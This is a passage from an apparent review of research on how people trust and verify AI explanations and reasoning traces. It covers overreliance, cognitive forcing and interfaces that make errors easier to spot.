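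Other evidence comes from conversation rather than displayed reasoning. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), which covered 15 interviews, people who praised the bot's listening cited moments when it paraphrased them, but they found stock phrases such as "wow, that's interesting" hollow. In *Listening and Mirroring* (Gomez, Khan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people rated a virtual counsellor as more empathic when it referred to details they had given. The counsellor also reassured them and validated their feelings, so the effect can't be attributed to repetition alone.

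Repetition could also reduce trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) found that people trusted a system less when it gave full explanations than when it gave none. It cites an earlier study whose researchers speculated that people may be less likely to follow advice if the explanation tells them what they already know.

Readers may also misjudge what a repeated fact does in a trace. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences would, if removed, change a later sentence. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In one problem, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing an earlier sentence that repeated the distance from the problem did not change it, presumably because the model could still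 read the distance in the prompt. Removing a remark about breaking the problem down step by step did change it. The study tested whether later sentences depended on earlier ones, not whether the final answer would change.

A direct test of how copying affects people would keep the argument and the recommendation the same and vary only whether the trace restates the reader's facts. It would need to measure both how much people trust the system and how often they accept wrong recommendations.

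### When explanations improve decisions

Explanations can help people both accept good advice and reject bad advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. The table compares people who saw only the model's prediction with people who also saw an explanation written by a language model.

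| What people saw | Accepted right predictions | Recovered from wrong ones | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The overall accuracy with explanations follows from the first two columns: 0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 72.5. People with explanations did better than the model alone, but they failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. An LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument, whereas the AI's reasoning in the hiring experiment lacked the most important fact.

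What people see alongside an answer also affects how well they judge it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers about documents. When they saw a language model's explanation, they worked quickly but accepted too many wrong answers. When they saw relevant passages from the document, they were about as accurate as people with the full text, and faster.

### Making readers check first

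*Cognitive forcing* makes people think about a problem before they can accept an AI's answer, for example by hiding the answer until they have given their own. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be mistaken. People often found the most effective methods the most frustrating.

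These methods don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such methods failed to reduce bias in psychiatric judgments about the risk of violence. Chen and colleagues also had every participant decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, but displaying the reasoning still increased agreement. Their study had no comparison group that skipped the first decision, so it can't show whether deciding first helped.

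Another approach is to make answers easier to check. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the problem. In the train example, an interface could show the two times from the timetable next to the "5 hours" in trace B, so that users could check the answer with one subtraction.

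Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested designs of this kind with 125 students. Each student judged ten solutions to school mathematics problems and tried to find the faulty step in any wrong ones. One group read ordinary text. The others used interactive versions that highlighted matching quantities in the problem and solution, and showed the reasoning as separate steps, lines of code or a diagram.

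Students judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with ordinary text and 85.6% with the interactive diagram. But nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected all of them would have scored 90%. Students found the faulty step 66.1% of the time with text and 85.2% with the diagram, which is better evidence that the diagram helped. The other two interactive versions also helped. The students knew they were supposed to look for errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would use these tools when they just want an answer.

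An interface can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display for the traces of AI agents that operate a computer. The display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.
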